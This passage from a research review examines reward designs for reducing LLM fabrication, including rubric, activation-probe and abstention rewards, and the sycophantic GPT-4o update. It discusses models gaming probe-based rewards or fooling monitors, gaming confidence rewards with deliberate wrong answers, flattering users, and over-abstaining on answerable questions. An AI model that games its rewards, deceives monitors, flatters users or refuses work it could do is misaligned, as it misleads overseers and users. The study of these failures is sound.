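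$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,r_c/r_t & \text{if required points are missing}\\ 0.8+0.2\,o_c/o_t & \text{if all required points are present}\end{cases}$$

and a rubric without optional points has a maximum of 0.8. The researchers combined coverage with the all-or-nothing support score G, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support. Their fullest reward is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R, where R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

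They also tested G + 0.1 log(1+F) + 0.1R, where F is the number of supported sentences. This is similar to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, but uses G instead of graded precision, so the results don't establish how well the original works. Each cell in the table gives the result for Qwen3-4B first and the DeepSeek-trained Llama model second. The first three measures come from factual questions, with and without a supplied text.

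| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% / 20.6% | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 20.8% / 4.6% |
| Support only | 41.2% / 51.2% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 10.8% / 1.6% |
| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8% / 49.6% | 0.42 / 0.22 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 20.6% / 2.4% |
| Support and rubric | 25.8% / 49.9% | 0.48 / 0.46 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 18.0% / 2.8% |
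| Support, rubric, relevance | 27.3% / 38.2% | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 29.2% / 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% / 14.9% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 37.6% / 5.6% |

The detail term was too small to stop the Llama model from shortening its answers. At 95% accuracy per sentence, going from 10 to 20 sentences lowers the chance that every sentence is supported from 60% to 36%, which reduces the average reward by 0.24 points. The detail term adds only about 0.06. Under the fullest rubric reward, the longer answer scores slightly higher if the ten extra sentences cover four more of ten required points, because it gains 0.13 points for coverage and loses 0.12 for support.

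When the rubric was the only reward, both models wrote much more than before training, and fewer of their answers were fully supported. A list of required points encourages a model to address every point, whether or not it knows the relevant fact. The judge can mark each point only as "covered" or "missing", so the rubric score doesn't separately penalize covering a point wrongly.

Wang and colleagues favour the fullest reward because it was the only one to improve both support and performance on unrelated tasks in both models. For the Llama model, though, it raised creative-writing wins by just 1.2 points, and the simpler combination of support and rubric produced far more fully supported factual answers.

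These averages obscure poor results on the kind of question a user might ask about Tarrow. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies without a source text, at most 1% of its answers were fully supported, whichever reward it was trained with. The Llama model did best with the detail and relevance terms. One judge rated 16% of its answers fully supported and another rated 41%, but those answers contained only about three to five factual sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing knowledge, which their training did not supply.

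### Rewards from the model's own activations

Fact checkers need evidence, and rubrics need a capable model to write them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal inside the model that would be easier to obtain. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. They start from the premise that a model's activations often distinguish true from false claims even when its answers do not.

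They trained small classifiers, or probes, on the activations of Gemma-3-12B. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check claims in the model's long answers. At every step the probes imitate a judgement that would otherwise require Gemini:

1. One probe finds the claims in an answer, for example that Tarrow received a knighthood in 1972.
2. Another estimates the chance that the claim is a fabrication.
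3. If the estimate is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Training multiplies the score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

An unreadable or irrelevant correction therefore earns little. Scoring an intervention this way cost about one ninetieth as much as having Gemini do it.

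Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduces hallucinations by 58%. During use, the probes monitor the answer, the model writes 32 versions of each intervention, and the probes select the best one. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 percentage points to placing interventions in the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes later text more accurate. Another 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves, and only 10 come from the trained model fabricating less by itself.

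With the same monitoring and with interventions in its text, the original model achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained system reached without interventions in the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from catching errors during use. A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes should expect a reduction closer to 10% than to 58%. Performance on standard benchmarks did not decline.

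If a reward probe reads the activations of the model being trained, that model can raise its score by changing its activations without making its claims more accurate. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the probes on the original, frozen model as it reads the trained model's text, so the trained model can affect those activations only through the words it writes. The trained model can still learn to write corrections that the frozen model misjudges, and it can exploit any systematic mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini.

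Even with the frozen model, the probes need to be checked after training. The selection among 32 interventions can use the trained model's activations, which assumes that the two models still represent claims in much the same way. Experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov give this assumption some indirect support, because a probe fitted before training still ranked statements correctly in models that had learned to bluff. But their reward did not depend on the probe, so training did not reward the models for deceiving it. Ranking claims is also easier than estimating how likely each one is to be fabricated. A probe can rank true claims above false ones and yet give both a much lower chance of being fabricated than before, in which case a fixed alarm threshold would miss many errors. Detecting this problem requires a new fact check of the trained model's answers, because the probe's scores cannot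 reveal it.

### Measured changes and side effects

The experiments define fabrication differently, so the table allows comparisons only between rows with the same model and measure.

| Reward | Model | Change in fabrication | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality judge only | Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims: 61.9% → 65.4% | AlpacaEval 54.7 → 55.0 |
| VeriScore, no relevance term described | Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims: 61.9% → 40.6% | AlpacaEval 54.7 → 42.2 |
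| Binary RAR | Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims: 61.9% → 37.5% | AlpacaEval 54.7 → 53.9; fewer than half as many claims in biographies |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-14B base | Unsupported biography claims: 53.2% → 38.8% | LongWiki recall 0.66 → 0.68 |
| All-or-nothing support | Qwen3-4B | Answers with an unsupported sentence: 78.6% → 58.8% | Coverage 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | Qwen3-4B | Answers with an unsupported sentence: 78.6% → 72.7% | Coverage 0.46 → 0.50; longer answers |
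| Rubric only | Qwen3-4B | Answers with an unsupported sentence: 78.6% → 90.3% | Coverage 0.46 → 0.55; more than twice as many factual sentences |
| Activation probes | Gemma-3-12B | 58% fewer hallucinations with monitoring, of which 10 points from the model itself | Extra computation during use; standard benchmark scores preserved |

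## Short-answer experiments with abstention and stated confidence

Fabrication is easier to count when each question has one short answer. Each reply is right, wrong or an abstention, so the model can give fewer wrong answers only by getting more questions right or abstaining more often. Abstaining more often does less harm if the abstentions replace wrong answers rather than right ones.

### When only correct answers earn a reward

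Rewarding only correct final answers can increase fabrication. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and any other response earned 0, including "I don't know", which every prompt told the model to reply if it didn't know the answer.

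They then tested the models on questions that nobody can answer, such as word problems with missing information or a question about where all aliens are located. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of 600 such word problems, down from 30%. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets, and Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax.

As a remedy, they had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones. In one example, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but no longer says where the list starts. The model with ordinary training assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. A model that had also trained on unsolvable problems replied that it didn't know.

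The table shows the effect of replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable word problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
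| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The right share of unsolvable problems depended on the model. The small mathematics model refused reliably only once 30% of the problems were unsolvable. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward gave them no incentive to do so. Refusing a solvable problem that was too hard earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer, so the training taught models to spot defective questions. The result on factual questions is also inconclusive, because that test contained only unanswerable ones and a model that refused them all would have scored 100%. Unlike those questions, a question about Edwin Tarrow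 has an answer, which the model may or may not know.

### Errors inside the reasoning

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025; earlier titled *The Hallucination Dilemma*) compares released reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training. The tests are TruthfulQA, the comparable Chinese test HalluQA, and HaluEval-QA, in which the model picks the true answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct replies, and its last row shows a model trained with the paper's own method, FSPO.

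| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base after FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

The largest drops are weak evidence about reinforcement learning because the distilled models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, without a reward. The score of 11.6% on HaluEval-QA also suggests a problem besides missing knowledge, perhaps replies without a usable verdict, since random guessing would get half the questions right. Comparing V3 with R1 is more informative. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

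They propose three causes, all arising from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

- **Noisy updates:** if the model is right with probability p, most samples teach it nothing and a few cause a large change. In their simplified setting, the standard deviation of an update is √((1−p)/p) times its average. That ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01.
- **Forced variety:** to find rare correct answers, the model has to keep sampling a wide range of answers, including false ones.
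- **Dead ends:** a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change.

These arguments explain why training might fail to correct an error, but they are less able to explain why a model would start giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. The second argument also assumes a minimum level of variety instead of deriving it.

Factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO) checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It also adjusts the advantage of each sentence. If the whole response has an advantage of −0.8, a supported sentence within it gets +0.8 and a contradicted one keeps −0.8. Training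 therefore makes a supported sentence more likely even when the final answer is wrong.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Their Qwen model improved on all three factual tests and rose from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. Part of this gain comes from reward training in general, because they started from a base model without dialogue training. Comparing FSPO with GRPO on the same data is fairer. FSPO did better than GRPO, whether GRPO's reward covered answers alone or also included the sentence scores. On HaluEval-QA the model has to choose one of two answers, so abstention cannot explain the gain. The model became better at telling true answers from false ones, or at least at reporting its choice.

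### What 100 questions can hide

The remaining experiments do reward abstention, so a lower error rate can result from very different changes in the model. The table shows an invented model that answers 100 questions, followed by three ways training might change it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44% | −10 |
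| Knows more | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78% | +50 |
| Recognises its limits | 38 | 20 | 42 | 66% | +18 |
| Answers less | 16 | 20 | 64 | 44% | −4 |

All three trained models make 20 errors instead of 50. The last one abstains at random, so it withholds 24 useful answers along with 30 false ones. The randomness is detectable from its accuracy on the questions it attempts, which hasn't changed. Its score for right minus wrong answers still rises, because most of the answers it withholds are wrong.

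### TruthRL: a separate score for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. One of the three, MuSiQue, requires combining several facts. Llama-3.3-70B judged each reply against a reference answer.

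They compared the method with seven others:

- **Prompting** tells the untrained model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.
- **SFT** trains the model to imitate the reference answers.
- **R-Tuning** samples 256 answers to each training question, changes the reference answer to "I don't know" if all of them are wrong, and then trains by imitation.
- **RFT** trains the model to imitate its own reasoning, selected so that it ends in the right answer or, where the model never finds one, in an abstention.
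- **RLHF** uses a preference reward.
- **RLKF** trains on preferences among correct answers, abstentions and errors.
- **The binary reward** gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the four question sets. Abstentions are the remainder after right and wrong answers.

| Method | Right, no documents | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong | Abstained |
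|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RFT | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

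Without documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 33 percentage points and right answers by only one. Abstaining at random on that many more questions would have reduced right answers by nearly 13 points. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 38% to 60%. This is good evidence that it learned something about which questions it tends to get wrong.

Comparing TruthRL with the binary reward is a stricter test, because the two methods differ only in how they score an abstention. Training with the binary reward raised the share of right answers, so TruthRL's nearly unchanged accuracy combines a gain from training with a loss from abstaining. Without documents, TruthRL's share of right answers was 5.7 points lower than the binary reward's, and its share of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower. With documents, the shares were 7.8 and 28.9 points lower, respectively.

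Average accuracy rose above the prompted model's only for Llama with documents. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. It abstained on more than two thirds of the questions.

On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, errors fell mainly because Llama got more answers right. Models are prone to guessing on these questions. Llama's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while right answers rose from about 50% to 69% and abstentions rose by only four points.

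Wei and colleagues also looked at questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while the models trained by imitation or with the binary reward fabricated answers to nearly all of them. Abstaining on such questions loses no correct answers, so this result can't show how often the model abstains when it could have answered correctly.

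### Reward variants that did worse

The researchers varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG with documents. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention a, then abstaining earns more on average when the chance of being right is below (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
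| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the best score for right minus wrong answers. That score, like the neutral reward, subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer. If an error did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the +0.5 version would do better.

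Other changes helped less than expected. One variant rewarded abstention only on questions the model had failed in all 256 earlier attempts. This improved results with the binary reward but slightly lowered the average score with the three-valued reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the earlier attempts going out of date as the model learns. Adding a reward for good reasoning raised the reasoning score in one of three versions and did not improve the answer score in any of them. DPO on a fixed dataset left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating it with fresh data reduced this to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

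The choice of grader had the largest effect. When a rule-based check replaced the language model as the judge during training, wrong answers fell to 3.6% and the score for right minus wrong was −3.6, so the model gave almost no right answers. A plausible reason is that simple rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes attempts look less successful than they are and abstention more rewarding. This run would look the best if measured by error rate alone.

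Larger models gained less. With documents, training reduced Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

### KnowRL: rewarding supported reasoning

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combined a reward for abstention with a check of the reasoning. A correct answer scores 2, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model gains or loses another point for its format. It also gains up to one point for the share of atomic claims in its reasoning that Wikipedia supports, according to GPT-4o-mini. Leaving the reasoning term aside, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, compared with one half in TruthRL.

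They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from its Chinese counterpart. On SimpleQA, the DeepSeek-distilled model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Its correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five of the 300 questions.

That test can't distinguish a model that recognises its limits from one that just answers less, because almost any answer the model withholds would have been wrong. The Chinese questions are slightly easier and more informative. Ren and colleagues ran each one five times with some sampling randomness. For the other model, Skywork-OR1, wrong answers fell from 57.9% to 28.4% and right answers fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. Its accuracy on attempted questions hardly changed, at 11.0% before and 10.3% after. The last row of the invented table shows the same pattern.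 On this test the model simply answered about half as often, although Ren and colleagues interpret the rise in abstention as awareness of knowledge boundaries.

Their own ablation also gives little credit to the reasoning check. The table shows results for the DeepSeek-distilled model on SimpleQA.

| Reward | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported reasoning | 80.7% | 17.3% |
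| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but −1 for abstaining | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Rewarding supported reasoning without scoring the answer led to more wrong answers. Adding the reasoning reward to the answer reward reduced wrong answers by three percentage points, or nine questions, but on the Chinese test the answer reward did much better alone. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from rewarding abstention, though the reasoning check may have other benefits. When Ren and colleagues averaged several runs, scores on difficult science and mathematics questions held steady or rose, so the caution about facts didn't spread to those tasks.

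### KARL: adjusting the reward to what the model can answer

A fixed reward for abstention can push a model towards excessive abstention early in training, because it always favours abstaining in groups of responses that contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that such groups made up most of those that influence abstention. Under TruthRL's reward, their models often ended up in what they call the abstention trap, where the model abstains on every question and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

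Their method makes the reward depend on the group:

- If at least one sampled answer is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1.
- If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error −1.

The first stage of training applies a plain reward to part of the data, giving 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. Under this reward, a group without a correct answer provides no training signal, so the model can improve its recall before it learns to abstain. The second stage applies the group-dependent reward to all the data.

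This rule can count a question as known even when the model usually gets it wrong. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question and each has a 30% chance of being right. At least one answer will be correct in 94% of groups, so training will nearly always push the model to answer, although 70% of its answers are wrong. At a success rate of 10%, all eight answers are wrong in 43% of groups, and abstention earns the reward in those groups.

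The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and abstaining replies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the trained models learned from NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test.

| Method | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
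| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| Correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |

Compared with prompting, KARL cut wrong answers on NaturalQuestions by 38.6 points and raised right answers by 4.0. Its share of right answers was 13.6 points lower than with training on correct answers only, so the model evidently declined some questions it could have answered correctly. Wrong answers therefore fell both because the model got better at answering and because it withheld many answers, most of them wrong.

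On NaturalQuestions, KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL's reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If one error outweighs two right answers, TruthRL's reward is the better choice on NaturalQuestions. The trade-off is much better on BioASQ, where KARL gives 18.7 points more right answers and 5.5 points more wrong ones.

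### How much the training questions matter

The same reward can produce very different amounts of abstention. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, and it then answered 23.5% of NaturalQuestions correctly and abstained on about half. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained the same model with the same three reward values on NaturalQuestions, and it answered 11.9% correctly and abstained on 83.0%. Prompts and training settings also differed, so the choice of training questions may not be the only cause. Either way, developers can't assume that a reward that worked for one group will lead to sensible caution elsewhere.

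Models trained to abstain on one kind of question can also over-abstain on other kinds. R-Tuning, which teaches abstention by imitation, produced the most extreme cases. After training on NaturalQuestions, the Llama model declined 88% of multiple-choice science questions, most of which it could answer before. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned from CRAG when to say "I don't know" declined 91% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. TruthRL's model abstained on only 2.7% of the arithmetic problems and got 84.6% right. Online training may have helped, because it penalises abstention whenever the other answers in the group are mostly correct, whereas imitation gives the model only fixed examples to copy.

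### Stating a confidence instead

RLCR, the confidence reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leaves readers to decide whether to trust an answer. Wei and colleagues describe it as effective for calibration but note that the model always answers.

Training a model to state calibrated confidence is more flexible than training it to abstain, because developers can choose the threshold afterwards. Suppose a model answers 40 questions at 90% confidence and 60 at 20%, and both figures are accurate. It gets 48 right and 52 wrong. If the chat program hides every answer below 50%, users see 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A medical service could set a higher threshold and a quiz app a lower one without retraining the model. This approach depends on the model staying calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. If it gives 40 answers about obscure lawyers at 90% confidence but only 40% are right, users will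 see 24 wrong answers instead of 4.

The form of the reward also matters. Wei and colleagues list two related methods, SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt. The table shows the highest average reward a model can earn under each formula, given an answer's chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | SaySelf | Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.33 |
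| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only RLCR rewards correctness separately. Under the other two formulas, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets the same reward as one that is certain to be right, given with 100% confidence. An unsure model could therefore increase its reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Experiments would need to test whether models trained with those formulas learn to do this, but it is less likely if training starts from a model that already tries to answer correctly.

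### From trivia to conversation

The tests of abstention make declining easier than in ordinary conversation. In TruthRL's experiments, as in those on the hallucination tax, the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure. A model that abstains with that instruction may still invent a biography when a user asks, without it, who Edwin Tarrow was.

A conversational question also seldom has a single short answer. A model might have high confidence that Tarrow was an immigration lawyer, moderate confidence that he worked in Leeds and no information about when he retired. The best reply states the first fact, hedges the second and includes an explicit "I don't know" for the third. A single score for the whole reply cannot favour this over a bare "I don't know" unless the grader accepts partial answers. Claim-by-claim rewards can make such distinctions, but most give little or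 no credit for admitting ignorance.

These experiments also don't include a second turn. A user may reply to an abstention with "just give me your best guess", or supply a detail that makes the question answerable, but a model trained only on isolated questions has not been trained to revise its first response. Binary RAR is closer to real dialogue because its training prompts came from real conversations, but it also scored one reply at a time.

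The mix of questions also differs. The prompted Llama model got 72% of questions right on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while the models in *KnowRL* got about 2% right on SimpleQA. Users ask both kinds of question, along with many that have no factual answer. A developer who trains mainly on questions the model fails will reward abstention most of the time, and may get a model that declines questions it could have answered correctly. Measuring this requires a test set with many questions the original model answers correctly, and a count of how many the trained model still answers correctly.

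## What deployed systems show

In the experiments so far, researchers changed a reward and measured what the model did afterwards. With a released product, outsiders usually see only the finished model. Baichuan is an exception because it described the reward behind Baichuan-M3, which is direct evidence about the training. When a new release merely has a lower error rate, a better reward is only one of several possible explanations.

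### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described its rewards in some detail after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, went wrong. The new version, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback that did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It explained its training and testing more fully in a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

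According to the second post, OpenAI's models first learn to imitate good answers and then go through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In choosing these signals, OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. Correctness and preference therefore both influence the training of a widely used chatbot. But OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights or explain how it checks correctness, so outsiders cannot tell how large the penalty for a false claim is.

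The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

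OpenAI tests many training adjustments separately before combining them, which can miss an effect that appears only in the combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the main reward scores a frank reply 0.30 points above a flattering one. Three changes to the training each shift the comparison 0.12 points towards flattery. The frank reply still scores higher with any one or two of these changes, but with all three the flattering reply scores 0.06 points higher.

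The tests of the combined model missed the problem too. The model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users liked the new version. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had been trained on the same kind of clicks, so a model that had only learned to get thumbs-up clicks would also have done well. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

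By Sunday 27 April, early usage had convinced OpenAI that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to hands-on testers' impressions, add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and let volunteers try some models early.

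One of these changes directly concerns fabrication. Before the episode, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block a release. Afterward, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to withhold a model, even when user trials look good.

The episode confirms that OpenAI used a preference signal from real users to train a deployed model shortly before the model's sycophancy became obvious. It does not show how much of the change the signal caused, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data. The case supports the controlled evidence that preference rewards can favour agreement, but neither account includes a rate of false statements, so it provides little evidence about whether the new model invented more facts.

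### Similar accuracy with a third of the errors

OpenAI has also published figures that separate abstentions from errors. In a post accompanying their theoretical paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answers |
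|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini leads by two percentage points when only correct answers count. If each correct answer earns one point, deducting 0.05 points for each error is enough to reverse the order.

Random abstention would not have produced this result. If o4-mini had answered only 48% of the questions, chosen at random, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini did much better on both counts. It may be able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini, or it may be better at abstaining on the ones it would get wrong. Asking both models for a best guess on every question would help distinguish these explanations, as it did in the experiment with Binary RAR.

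The comparison fits the theory that penalising guesses in grading encourages models to abstain, but it does not show that the reward caused the difference. The models belong to different generations, and their training may have differed in many other ways. Training a model to imitate examples of good abstentions could have had the same effect as penalising errors. The post uses the table to illustrate how accuracy scores hide errors, and does not attribute the difference to a particular training stage.

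GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, far more than either model in the table. Search can therefore raise a model's accuracy by much more than the difference between these two models, without any change to its reward.

Ynetnews' *Advanced OpenAI models hallucinate more than older versions, internal report finds* describes an earlier comparison with the opposite result. On PersonQA, an OpenAI test of factual accuracy, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini fabricated more often than the older o1 and GPT-4o, at a rate of nearly half in the worst case. This resembles the hallucination tax that Shi and colleagues measured after reward training on mathematics. But o1 was already a reasoning model, so training a model to reason cannot by itself explain why o3 did worse than o1. OpenAI could have changed the reward, the data or how readily the model answers. The last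 is a plausible part of the explanation, since o4-mini abstained on just 1% of SimpleQA.

The SimpleQA table does not show whether users accept a model that declines half of the hard questions. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*, from August 2025, reports that users demanded GPT-4o back after GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by letting paying subscribers choose it. The protest is not evidence that people dislike abstentions, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than how readily it says "I don't know".

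### What OpenAI reports about its newer models

OpenAI also tests its models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looks for false claims in the answers. Aigazine, a technology news site, gives these figures from the system card for GPT-5.2, the technical document that accompanied its release:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
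|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 before falling, so the size of the improvement depends on which model is the baseline. Answers with a major error became 34% less common compared with GPT-5.1, but 21% less common compared with GPT-5. The grader is also a language model, so the figures depend on what it can find on the web and how well it reads the results.

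OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it reported for a later model on the day of the model's release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The earliest copies listed a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later that afternoon listed 2% and 9.4%. By the next day OpenAI had restored the original figures. Astra's rate is 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and 79% lower in the temporary ones.

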